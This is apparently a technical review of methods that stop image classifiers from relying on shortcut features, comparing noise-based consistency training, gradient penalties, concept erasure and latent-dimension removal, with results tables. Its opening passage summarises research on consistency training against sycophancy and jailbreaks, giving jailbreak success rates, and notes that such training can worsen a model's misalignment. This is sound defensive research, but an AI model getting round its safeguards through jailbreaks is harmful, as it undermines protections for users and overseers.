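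Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared consistency training on outputs and on activations in language models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They paired a clean prompt with a copy containing either the user's support for a wrong answer or a jailbreak, which is text designed to make the model fulfil a harmful request. In the output version, the model answers the clean prompt and then learns to give the same answer to the altered prompt. In the activation version, training minimises the squared distance between the model's activations on the two prompts, over the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

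Both versions reduced agreement with wrong opinions about equally. Against jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results differed:

| Consistency term | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Outputs | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The harmless requests in this test looked harmful. Combining the output and activation terms gave almost the same result as the output term alone, perhaps because the output term had a weight of 1 and the activation term only 0.0001. In a smaller model, training on outputs pushed the activations further apart, and training on activations barely reduced the output loss. Agreement at one level therefore does not guarantee agreement at the other. The consistency term should compare whatever has to stay constant, which is the output for a classifier that should ignore a shortcut.

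### Whether the clean output is a fixed target

The consistency term can pull the noisy output towards the clean one, or pull both towards each other. SITAR does the latter by letting gradients pass through both outputs. Irpan and colleagues' activation-based method uses the original model's activations on the clean prompt as a fixed target, so training changes only the response to the altered prompt.

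A fixed target is useful only if the model already behaves well on clean inputs. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples in which the model refused the clean request, and warn that training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), Africa and Mani have since shown that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

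The shortcut problem does not meet this condition, because a clean ColorMNIST image still contains the misleading cue, its colour. In Irpan and colleagues' data, the cue appears only in the altered prompt. A target from a frozen ERM classifier would follow colour, and the consistency term would then train the new classifier to recover colour from the noisy representation, so the target has to change along with the classifier.

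One could still use the current classifier's clean output and block gradients through it. Suppose the classifier is f(z) = wz, with a single coordinate and noise δ of variance s². The gradient of the consistency term with respect to w is then

through both outputs: 2wδ²

through the noisy output only: 2wδ(z + δ)

Both average to 2ws², because zδ averages to zero, but the second gradient varies much more when the noise is small. With z = 1 and s = 0.01, the largest noise level in SITAR's Waterbirds experiment, the second gradient's standard deviation for one example is about 100 times its average. With gradients through both outputs, the ratio is only about 1.4, so SITAR's choice is better for small noise. For a curved classifier, the averages also differ, because noise shifts the average output.

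If the consistency term is a cross-entropy, letting gradients flow through the clean output can also make the classifier more confident. The cross-entropy between the clean and noisy predictions equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, so minimising it also favours low entropy. If the clean prediction is treated as a fixed target, its entropy is constant and the two losses have the same gradient. Zheng and colleagues call their classification term a KL divergence, but their formula is the cross-entropy.

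### Clean or noisy inputs for the prediction loss

When the noise is small and λ is large, computing the prediction loss on clean rather than noisy inputs makes little difference. With two classes and λ = 10, it would weaken the Jacobian penalty by at most about 2.5%.

The choice between a clean and a noisy prediction loss matters more when the noise is strong. A noisy loss then makes colour less useful for prediction. With a clean loss, colour stays as useful as before, so the consistency term alone has to outweigh that benefit. The noisy loss therefore suppresses the shortcut more strongly when the directions are right, but it also blurs any core feature that receives noise by mistake, so the clean loss is safer when the choice of directions is uncertain.

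In DiGN's ablation, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis both removed the consistency term and moved the prediction loss from clean to noisy images. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images fell from 72.8% to 67.8%, but either change could be responsible. A better experiment would test the two changes separately and together.

### Random or worst-case perturbations

Worst-case perturbations still require choosing directions, because a search within a sphere finds whichever direction the classifier is most sensitive to, whether that direction carries a shortcut or a core feature. For a classifier with one linear output, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, as it is with isotropic noise. In the worked example on colour and shape, equal noise on both features never made the classifier follow shape.

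The search can use SITAR's scales if the perturbation on axis i is vᵢuᵢ and the vector u has length at most ε. With one linear output, the largest squared change is

ε² Σᵢ vᵢ² wᵢ²

Random noise of strength α gives the same expression on average, with α in place of ε, so the two methods then differ only in how much computation they need. Virtual adversarial training needs an extra gradient computation to find the perturbation, and Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis used seven search steps when they trained TRADES for comparison. With several outputs, the worst-case penalty depends only on the most sensitive direction, while the random penalty sums over all of them.

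A gradient-based search can also miss a dependence that strong random noise reveals. For example, the earlier step classifier has zero slope at both colours, so the search has no gradient to follow.

DiGN's varying noise strength would be easy to add to SITAR by drawing α uniformly between 0 and a maximum for each example. Large draws would help detect abrupt changes in the classifier's output far from the example, while small draws would help detect local slopes. The average of α² would be a third of the squared maximum, so the maximum would have to be about 1.7 times the fixed α to give the same small-noise penalty. DiGN's results concern noisy images, so they are not evidence that varying α would help against shortcuts.

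### The weight λ

Pal and colleagues varied λ on ColorMNIST with α = 1 and β = 2.

| λ | OOD result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Like ERM, although the noise is present |
| 0.01 and 0.1 | Modest gains, slow convergence |
| 1, 5 and 10 | Large gains, approaching the 75% ceiling |

This result seems to conflict with Pal and colleagues' statement that any non-zero α shifts the classifier away from the shortcut. At λ = 0, the noise penalises sensitivity to colour, but too weakly to change what the classifier relies on. They themselves call the consistency objective the active mechanism when discussing the λ sweep.

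With α = 1, the worked example predicts that the change should occur near λ = 2.5 if shape lies on one axis and near λ = 0.6 if it is spread evenly over four. The large gains at λ = 1 fit the four-axis version, which is also more realistic for handwritten digits. The modest gains below 1 suggest that the change is more gradual than the example predicts, possibly because some digits are easier to recognise by shape than others.

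Too large a weight can also do harm. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, training on altered images gave an accuracy of 69.4%. The consistency term gave the following results:

| λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (no altered images) | 62.8% |
| 1 | 68.6% |
| 5 | 70.6% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 20 | 68.7% |

The consistency term beat ordinary augmentation only at λ = 5 and 10, and it lost this advantage when the images were altered more heavily. With ten successive transformations per image, accuracy at λ = 10 was 69.0%, compared with 69.7% for ordinary augmentation. Yang and colleagues believe that the term was then enforcing equal outputs for images whose correct label the transformations had changed.

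SITAR carries the same risk because almost every dimension, including those for core features, receives some noise. As λ grows without limit, the classifier with the lowest loss is one that gives the same logits for every input. Setting v to exactly zero on trusted dimensions would allow a much larger λ.

*Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) found that, on ImageNet, stability training was much less sensitive to its settings than data augmentation was. In SITAR's sweep, a broad range of values also worked well, from 1 to at least 10, but values below a minimum did not.

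Values of λ do not carry over between methods. DiGN uses 0.2 to 0.3 with a KL divergence, while SITAR uses 10 to 50 with squared logit differences. Zhang and colleagues define TRADES with λ dividing the classifier's output inside the consistency term, so a smaller λ means a stronger penalty. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis write the same method with λ as a multiplier.

Even within SITAR, λ has to be interpreted together with α. In the CelebA setting λα² is 0.1, which brought only modest gains on ColorMNIST. A sweep should therefore report λα² and the size of the consistency term during training, and λ should be chosen again whenever α changes.

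Choosing λ on validation images that contain the same shortcut as the training images tends to give too small a value, as with α. In their later experiments with pretrained encoders, Pal and colleagues selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the classifier gets wrong most often. This avoids the problem if the validation set includes images that contradict the shortcut, but someone has to label the shortcut in those images.

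## Alternatives to noise: penalising the gradient or removing the direction

For small noise, the consistency term penalises how fast the logits change along the noisy direction. Training code can also compute this rate and penalise it without adding noise. A more drastic option is to remove the direction from the representation, so that the classifier's output cannot depend on it.

### Penalising the derivative

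Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop* (1991), trained networks to ignore small changes to an image, such as a slight rotation of a handwritten digit. They rotated each image by a tiny angle, took the difference from the original and divided it by the angle. This gives a tangent vector t, the direction in which the image moves as it starts to rotate. Their loss is

loss = E + μ Σᵢ ‖G′(x) tᵢ‖²

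Here E is the ordinary loss on the unaltered images, G′(x) is the Jacobian of the network's output, and μ is the weight of the penalty. The sum runs over the chosen transformations. A network with zero derivative for horizontal and vertical shifts also has zero derivative for diagonal ones, so penalising a few directions covers all their combinations.

They compared the penalty with training on distorted data in a toy task. A small network learned a curve with three flat stretches, either from several points on each stretch or from one point per stretch plus a penalty on the slope there. The network reached stable performance after 8,000 passes through the data with the extra points and after 1,300 with the penalty. Each pass also required less computation with the penalty, so training was about ten times faster overall.

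Simard and colleagues explain that distorted copies add little information because they are so similar to the originals. Larger distortions would add more, but the correct answer stays the same only under small ones. Penalising the derivative avoids this limit because the penalty's weight, μ, can be large even though the derivative describes an infinitesimal change.

This argument is weaker against SITAR. A digit keeps its label however far its colour changes, so the noise on a pure colour axis can be large, and raising λ strengthens the penalty without adding noise. The remaining advantage of a derivative penalty is that it computes the squared slope exactly, whereas SITAR estimates it from one random draw. But a derivative penalty does not penalise the step classifier described earlier, because that classifier is flat at the training points.

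### Correcting a trained network

Dreyer and colleagues penalise the derivative along a latent direction. Their method, RR-ClArC (Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation), starts from a trained network and a signal CAV h for the unwanted property. It freezes the layers up to the one where h lies and fine-tunes the rest with an extra loss:

L = (∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · h)²

Here a is the latent representation, f(a) is the list of logits, and m holds one number per class. If every entry of m is 1, the penalty covers only the sum of the logits. With two classes, a move along h could then raise one logit and lower the other by the same amount, which changes the prediction without any penalty. Dreyer and colleagues therefore set each entry to −1 or +1 at random for every image. The cross terms average to zero, which leaves

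average L = Σₖ (∇ₐfₖ · h)² = ‖J h‖²

SITAR's consistency term penalises this quantity when the noise is small and lies along h. The main differences between RR-ClArC and targeted noise are therefore how they find the direction and whether they penalise sensitivity beyond the immediate neighbourhood of each example.

Two older ClArC methods overwrite the coordinate along h instead. During fine-tuning, A-ClArC sets every image's coordinate to the average for images with the artifact. P-ClArC sets it to the average for clean images at test time and needs no fine-tuning.

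Unlike random noise, A-ClArC's shift can leave the classifier's weight on the shifted coordinate unchanged. If every fine-tuning image has the same coordinate c, a linear classifier's weight on that coordinate adds the same constant to its output for every image. Training can then correct the predictions by changing only the bias. No bias can cancel random noise, because the noise changes with every draw.

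#### Results

The table lists accuracy on clean test images, then accuracy when every test image contains the artifact. Bone Age is the set of hand X-rays with added brightness, and ISIC is the set of skin-lesion images with a hidden message.

| Dataset and network | Untreated | A-ClArC | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age, VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
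| Bone Age, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Bone Age, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| ISIC, VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| ISIC, ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| ISIC, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest biased accuracy in all six cases, although its lead over P-ClArC on Bone Age with VGG-16 is well within the margin of error. It also had the highest or joint highest biased accuracy with all three networks on ImageNet and CelebA. It lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points on ImageNet, with planted timestamps, but by 4.0 points on Bone Age with ResNet-18 and 5.5 on ISIC with EfficientNet. Dreyer and colleagues expect such losses when the artifact's direction overlaps with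 useful features.

P-ClArC is much less predictable. It nearly matched RR-ClArC in the first row, but on ISIC it reduced EfficientNet's clean accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7%. Overwriting the coordinate also disturbs any useful feature that overlaps with h, and the later layers cannot adapt. Anyone using P-ClArC should check clean accuracy first.

RR-ClArC increased VGG-16's training time by about 20% on average, ranging from 2% on Bone Age to 67% on CelebA. The penalty weight also needs tuning for each network, since the best value on Bone Age was 10⁸ for VGG-16 but 5 × 10¹¹ for EfficientNet.

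Dreyer and colleagues also tested RRR (Right for the Right Reasons), which penalises the gradient on pixels that a mask marks as irrelevant. With VGG-16, it raised accuracy on the biased ImageNet test set from 43.5% to 49.6%, but it had no effect on Bone Age, where brightness affects the whole image and the mask covers every pixel. A latent direction can represent a property like brightness without a mask.

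#### Correcting only one class

A feature can be a shortcut for one class and useful for another. Dreyer and colleagues added the timestamps to pictures of tench, a fish, but similar features help identify classes such as "digital clock". A-ClArC and P-ClArC lowered VGG-16's accuracy on those classes. RR-ClArC preserved it when m was 1 for "tench" and 0 for every other class, which limited the penalty to the tench logit.

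A noise-based method could do the same by comparing only the tench logit in its consistency term. It would also have to compute the prediction loss on the clean representation, since computing it on the noisy one penalises reliance on the direction for every class.

#### What the TCAV score misses

To measure the remaining dependence on the artifact, Dreyer and colleagues used TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The score is the share of biased images for which moving along h would raise the logit:

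TCAV = share of biased images with ∇ₐf · h > 0

The TCAV score counts only the sign of each slope, and a score near 0.5 should indicate that the artifact has no consistent effect. Because it ignores the size of the slopes, the score can understate or overstate how much a method reduces sensitivity to the artifact. On ISIC with ResNet-18, RR-ClArC moved the score only from 1.00 to 0.76, while the average absolute slope fell by about 99%. On CelebA with VGG-16, A-ClArC brought the score closer to 0.5, from 0.37 to 0.44, while the average slope rose by about 3%. The average absolute slope should therefore accompany any TCAV score.

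### Unlimited noise amounts to projection

For a linear classifier, removing a direction is the limiting case of adding noise to it. Let w be the classifier's weights and h a unit direction that receives noise of strength α. With squared error, as in the earlier example, the noisy prediction loss and the consistency term together add

(1 + λ) α² (w·h)²

to the average loss. As α grows without limit, the loss stays finite only if w·h = 0. Such a classifier gives the same output for z as for its projection z − (h·z)h, from which the component along h is missing. Conversely, any linear classifier trained on the projected representation is equivalent to one with w·h = 0. Both methods therefore choose the best classifier from the same set. The result also holds for cross-entropy, whose average also grows without limit unless w·h = 0.

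In the earlier colour and shape example, let A stand for (1 + λ)α² and put noise on colour alone. The best weights are

colour weight = 0.6 / (0.84 + A)

shape weight = 0.5 − 0.4 × colour weight

Both weights are 0.357 at A = 0.84, and above that value the classifier follows shape. At A = 10, the colour weight is 0.055. As A goes to infinity, the colour weight approaches zero and the shape weight approaches 0.5, which is what a model without access to colour would learn. Here, moderate noise on colour alone already gives the same predictions as projection. SITAR also puts noise on shape, so all its weights shrink to zero together in the limit.

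A non-linear classifier can behave differently under the two methods. Very strong noise almost always pushes the coordinate far outside its normal range, so the prediction loss does little to constrain the classifier's output at the normal values it will receive at test time. The consistency term adds this constraint by penalising differences between the output at a normal value and the output at a noisy one.

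### Erasing a concept from the representation

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest edit that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept. "Prevents" means that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess can, a condition called linear guardedness. The paper proves that this is equivalent to the average representation being the same with and without the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the edit is

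r(z) = z − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(z − m)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Here d is the difference between the two averages, m is the overall average and Σ is the covariance of z. The formula uses both directions compared in the discussion of CAVs. It uses the separating weights Σ⁻¹d to measure how much of the concept is present, then moves the representation along d, the signal CAV. An orthogonal projection uses d for both steps, so it also deletes unrelated variation along d.

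LEACE does less damage than simpler erasure methods to a network that is not retrained afterwards. In one test, erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a similar method that ignores correlations between features. But an unregularised linear classifier retrained after the edit makes the same predictions with LEACE as with orthogonal projection along d, because both restrict it to w·d = 0. Unlimited noise along d imposes the same restriction.

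Retraining can also bring back some of the unwanted behaviour. In another test, LEACE removed gender from the text representations used by a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often their profession was correctly recognised fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Linear guardedness equalises men's and women's average scores over all professions combined, which does not guarantee equal treatment within each profession.

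#### When the concept and the label are correlated

Shortcuts correlate with the label by definition, and this creates a conflict for LEACE. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that if a concept and a label are correlated, no representation can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The average representation is the same with and without the concept.
- This also holds among examples with the same label.
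- A linear classifier can still use the representation to predict the label.

In ColorMNIST, a classifier that uses only shape gives red images a higher average score than green ones, because shape and colour are correlated in the training data. LEACE removes this difference. In the colour and shape example, the output must then be proportional to shape − 0.4 × colour, so the classifier gives colour a negative weight instead of ignoring it.

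He and colleagues found the same effect in chest X-rays. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the chest tube used to treat it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.61 for telling pneumothorax images with a tube from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube. For pneumothorax images without a tube, AUROC fell only from 0.89 to 0.81.

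Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages separately within each label. This follows the earlier advice to estimate a CAV from red and green images with the same label.

| Measure (AUROC) | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

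TC-LEACE recovered most of the linear classifier's loss, but it needs images with every combination of concept and label, so it cannot work on training sets like SITAR's CelebA set, where the shortcut and the label always agree. Its benefit also depends on a strong correlation. Across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most of them weakly correlated, the improvement over LEACE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

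A more basic weakness is that both forms of erasure left much of the information about the tube in place, as the last row of the table shows. That row gives the result for the better of a linear classifier and a neural network trained to find the tube. On CelebA, 91% to 97% of the shortcut information survived LEACE. A neural classifier trained on an erased representation could therefore learn the shortcut again. Noise and gradient penalties also leave the shortcut available, but they penalise the classifier for using it.

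Erasing the concept during training might not solve this. *LEACE* proposes it as future work, but warns that gradient descent could get around the constraint by encoding the concept non-linearly. RR-ClArC rules this out in the layers it freezes, but SITAR keeps training its encoder, so the re-encoding could still happen there.

### Discarding latent dimensions

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, remove whole latent dimensions without labels for the shortcut. Their method has three steps.

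1. A VAE divides its latent representation into a small part z₁ and the remainder z₂. The decoder rebuilds the image from both parts, while a first classifier uses only z₁.
2. Joint training sends the classification gradient only into z₁. This favours whatever predicts the label with the least information, which is often the shortcut. Other details of the image end up in z₂ because the decoder needs them.
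3. The user freezes the encoder, discards z₁ and trains a second classifier on z₂.

The researchers tested the separation on CelebA by adding a small blue patch to 90% of the images with blond hair. They kept one part of the representation, z₁ or z₂, and replaced the other with random numbers. Images rebuilt from the original z₁ always contained the patch but showed different faces. Those rebuilt from the original z₂ resembled the original face and usually had no patch.

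Like SITAR, Chroma-VAE relies on the shortcut being the easier feature. If the core feature is easier to encode, the method will discard it. The size of z₁ also matters, because a larger z₁ has room for core features. The user can check for both problems by inspecting reconstructed images.

Pal and colleagues found that most of the method's robustness disappears when another classifier replaces nearest neighbours. They attribute this to a reduced copy of the shortcut in z₂. If the copy is a tenth of the original size, it contributes a hundredth as much to squared distances, but a linear classifier can restore it by making one weight ten times larger. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues present the choice of second classifier as flexible, and mention only that nearest neighbours can do better on small datasets. The mechanism is plausible, but Pal and colleagues give no accuracy figures for their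 replacement test, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Adding equal noise to every dimension of z₂ while training the second classifier could help, because the tenfold weight would then incur a penalty a hundred times larger. Neither paper tests this combination.

### Ablating sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders allow more selective removal, because a user can set a single feature to zero. Brzozowski and Chung tested this by deleting gender features from a profession classifier. A user can delete only the features that the autoencoder's dictionary contains. In their standard autoencoders with about 4,000 features, roughly 20% never activated, although their own training method reduced this share to almost zero.

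Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, uses such features to edit an image classifier's final weights permanently. To suppress a feature, the method changes the weight on each activation j to

wⱼ′ = wⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

where cⱼ is the feature's decoder value for that activation and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppressing the main "church" feature in a ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on other classes. Suppressing a "tower" feature was less clean. Accuracy fell for petrol pumps, hardly changed for churches and rose slightly for chain saws.

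Unlike projection, this edit can change the weights of a class that did not respond to the feature. Suppose the feature's direction is (0.8, 0.6) and a class has weights (0.6, −0.8), which are at right angles to it. Projection leaves these weights unchanged. With α = 1, the SALVE formula changes them to (0.12, −0.32), and the class now responds slightly to the feature. Flovik tested control over predictions, not robustness to shortcuts, so a user should measure accuracy on all classes after such an edit.

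### Which method to use

The published comparisons do not show whether noise or a gradient penalty works better, because Dreyer and colleagues did not test random noise and Pal and colleagues did not test any ClArC method. The choice therefore depends mainly on what the user has available.

RR-ClArC is the best-supported option for an already-trained network if some examples are labelled for the artifact. For a linear classifier, projection or TC-LEACE followed by retraining is simpler and has no penalty weight to tune. Noise is most attractive when the classifier is non-linear and the shortcut takes widely separated values, because large noise can reveal a dependence that a derivative misses. Without shortcut labels, the user has to rely on SITAR's or Chroma-VAE's assumption about which features are shortcuts.

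| Method | What it needs | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SITAR | Class labels and a disentangled representation | An autoencoder; tuning α and λ | Suppresses a core feature that correlates strongly with the label |
| Noise along a CAV | Examples labelled for the property | A second pass through the classifier; tuning α and λ | A badly aligned CAV |
| Tangent Prop | A known, smooth transformation of the input | Derivatives for each transformation | Misses abrupt changes away from the data |
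| RR-ClArC | A trained network and a CAV | About 20% more training time for VGG-16; a wide search for the penalty weight | Loss of clean accuracy; misses abrupt changes |
| A-ClArC | A trained network and a CAV | Ordinary fine-tuning | Leaves much of the sensitivity in place |
| P-ClArC | A trained network and a CAV | Almost none | Collapse of clean accuracy |
| LEACE | Examples labelled for the concept | One matrix calculation | Leans against the concept; neural networks can still detect it |
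| TC-LEACE | Examples of every combination of concept and label | One matrix calculation | Neural networks can still detect the concept |
| Chroma-VAE | Class labels and a shortcut that is easy to encode | A VAE and a second classifier | A reduced copy of the shortcut remains |
| Deleting sparse autoencoder features | A dictionary and a way to identify the unwanted features | Training the dictionary | Entangled or missing features |

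## Testing the trained classifier, and the results reported so far

An evaluation needs a direct measurement of sensitivity, accuracy for each group of images, and control runs that leave out parts of the method to show that the classifier ignores the chosen direction and that the injected noise caused any improvement in OOD accuracy. A rise in OOD accuracy alone does not prove either claim.

### Measuring sensitivity

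The most direct test changes the latent representation along the chosen direction and nowhere else. For axis j, the test code takes the latent means of each test image, replaces coordinate j with its value from another randomly chosen image, and runs the classifier again. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the margin, which is the difference between the two logits. A suitable measure is therefore

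sensitivity to j = average |margin after − margin before| / standard deviation of the margin

If the direction h is not an axis, the code swaps the component h·z instead. The swapped values come from real images, so the changes are as large as those that occur in use. The test therefore also detects the step classifier described earlier, whose derivative is zero at both colours.

Dividing by the margin's standard deviation matters because strong noise shrinks the whole output. In the worked example on colour and shape, noise with a = 11 reduced the colour weight from 0.714 to 0.093. But the standard deviation of the output also fell, from 0.82 to 0.18, so the sensitivity defined above fell only from 0.87 to 0.51. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore shrinkage. Comparing this sensitivity with the sensitivity to other axes, and with that of an ERM classifier on the same representation,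 shows whether it is large or small.

A second test changes the property in the image and encodes the image again. In *H-SPLID* (2025), Miklautz, Shi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on images of two handwritten digits side by side, using a network trained to name the left one. They altered only the right digit, with an attack that searches for the most harmful pixel changes. The attack reduced accuracy from 96.9% to 31.8% for a network trained the ordinary way, but only from 97.1% to 87.5% for one trained with their method, which separates useful latent dimensions from the rest. For natural photographs, they attacked or replaced the background.

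A classifier that passes the latent test but fails this one is probably using the leaked copies of the property discussed earlier. The edit must leave the core feature intact, because changing that feature should change the output.

### Accuracy by group

Two labels and two shortcut values give four groups of test images. A report should give the accuracy and number of images for each group, because the overall average depends on the group sizes. A classifier that uses only the shortcut has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, as does one that always gives the same answer, while random guessing has a worst-group accuracy of about 50%.

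Small groups make the worst-group figure imprecise. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so each image changes the group's accuracy by 0.56 percentage points. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error from the choice of test images is about 3 points. Training with more seeds does not reduce this error, because every run is tested on the same 180 images.

### Control runs

Four controls help to identify what caused an improvement:

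- **No consistency term (λ = 0).** The noise remains, so any loss of robustness comes from removing the term.
- **No noise (α = 0), with the same autoencoder.** This run measures how much the latent representation contributes by itself.
- **Equal noise on every dimension.** The total variance should match that of the targeted noise.
- **Shuffled v.** The code assigns the same scores to the wrong dimensions, which preserves the total variance and its unevenness.

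The shuffle must stay fixed throughout a run, because reshuffling for every batch gives each dimension the same variance on average, which is nearly the same as equal noise. With ten dimensions, a random shuffle has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the highest score where it was, so this control needs several runs, each with a different shuffle.

On ColorMNIST, Pal and colleagues found that accuracy stayed near that of ERM with either λ = 0 or equal noise. The first version of their paper reports no such controls for photographs or tissue images, so the autoencoder could be responsible for part of the improvement on those datasets.

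Every comparison also needs several seeds. If two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over n seeds each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

A difference of less than about two standard errors is weak evidence, and with only three seeds the bar should be higher still.

### Results without counterexamples

Besides ColorMNIST, Pal and colleagues tested SITAR on images from CelebA (faces), Waterbirds (birds), BAR (actions) and Camelyon17 (tissue). For CelebA, they used the hair-colour task and added a second task, recognising attractiveness, in which smiling was the shortcut.

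For the first version's CelebA and Waterbirds experiments, all counterexamples (images in which the shortcut contradicts the label) were removed from the training and validation sets. The test sets kept all four groups. Images were reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and results were averaged over three seeds.

The comparison includes two reweighting methods. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains one classifier, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. LfF (Learning from Failure) also gives misclassified images more weight. The table shows worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

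| Method | CelebA, hair colour | CelebA, attractiveness | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.5% / 64.2% | 15.3% / 54.4% | 23.9% / 56.8% |
| JTT | 26.3% / 64.7% | 20.9% / 54.4% | 18.8% / 62.3% |
| LfF | 25.3% / 62.1% | 15.5% / 53.0% | 22.2% / 57.8% |
| Chroma-VAE | 54.4% / 82.0% | 53.1% / 66.9% | 11.2% / 70.5% |
| SITAR | 58.9% / 81.1% | 61.0% / 63.6% | 31.0% / 57.1% |

SITAR's lead over ERM on the two CelebA tasks is far too large to be chance. Its 4.5-point lead over Chroma-VAE on hair colour is less certain. If blond men are the worst group for both methods, that lead is a difference of 8 images out of 180. The paper also reports a standard deviation of zero for Chroma-VAE on both CelebA tasks, which suggests that the figures come from a single run or were taken from elsewhere.

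The training images for the attractiveness task show attractive people who are not smiling and unattractive people who are. Pal and colleagues call these the majority groups, but the opposite combinations are more common in the test set, with 11,259 images against 8,703. The training set therefore creates an artificial shortcut by reversing the usual relation between smiling and the attractiveness label, though the task is still a valid test of whether a classifier ignores smiling.

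On Waterbirds, SITAR has the highest worst-group accuracy but misclassifies 69% of that group, whereas random guessing would misclassify about 50%. Its average accuracy is only 0.3 points above ERM's, so accuracy probably fell in at least one other group. Always answering "landbird" would give an average accuracy of 77.8%, higher than any method in the table. The noise penalty in this experiment was very weak (λα² = 0.001), so stronger settings might do better.

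The weak results of JTT and LfF are little evidence of SITAR's merits, because both methods rely on the first classifier's mistakes to find counterexamples, and these training sets contain no counterexamples. Chroma-VAE is the only competing method in the table designed for such training sets.

### Results with pretrained encoders

The revised paper adds experiments with pretrained encoders and the standard training sets, which include counterexamples. SITAR and JTT both have a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, SITAR has 87.3% and JTT has 86.7%.

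Pal and colleagues took the baseline scores from other papers, and those scores vary from paper to paper. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also lists 86.7% for JTT on Waterbirds, but *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists 83.8%. The gap between these two figures is almost five times SITAR's lead. The results therefore support the claim that SITAR performs about as well as JTT, but not that it performs better.

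The paper describes the encoder in these experiments as frozen in one passage and fine-tuned in another. The difference matters because a frozen encoder cannot enlarge its representations to make the noise relatively small. The BAR experiment also has the class-numbering problem described earlier.

#### Why the two sets of results are not comparable

SITAR's accuracy on Waterbirds was 31.0% in one test and 87.3% in another that used a pretrained encoder. The training images and the method of choosing settings also differed, so these scores don't show how much the encoder alone contributed.

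The standard Waterbirds training set contains 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, according to *SAGE* (2026). Together they make up only 5% of the images, but they give the classifier direct evidence that the background can mislead. Pal and colleagues' first experiment left out a much larger share of CelebA. It excluded women without blond hair and blond men, who together make up 45% of the images. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) counts 71,629 such women and 1,387 such men in the standard training set.

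Ordinary training (ERM) also does much better in the standard setting. *Optimal Transport Reweighting* lists a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% for ERM on Waterbirds, compared with 23.9% in Pal and colleagues' first experiment. ERM gains about 39 points from the change of setting, while SITAR gains 56.

The counterexamples also affect SITAR's noise scales. Without them, a latent coordinate that perfectly encodes the shortcut has a correlation of 1 with the label. In the standard sets, if the two classes have equal weight, as in SITAR's calculation, that correlation is about 0.90 for the background in Waterbirds and 0.48 for gender in CelebA. A coordinate that perfectly encodes hair colour, the CelebA label, still has a correlation of 1. In the standard CelebA set, the gender axis therefore gets the most noise only if the encoder represents hair colour poorly or spreads it over several dimensions.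 This could be one reason SITAR does not outperform JTT there.

### Camelyon17

The Camelyon17 experiment tests tumour detection in lymph-node tissue, with training images from three hospitals and OOD images from two others. SITAR's OOD accuracy is 83.26 ± 2.13%, compared with 81.63 ± 0.63% for ERM, 81.78 ± 2.53% for JTT and 74.45 ± 0.65% for Chroma-VAE. Pal and colleagues call SITAR's advantage clear and significant.

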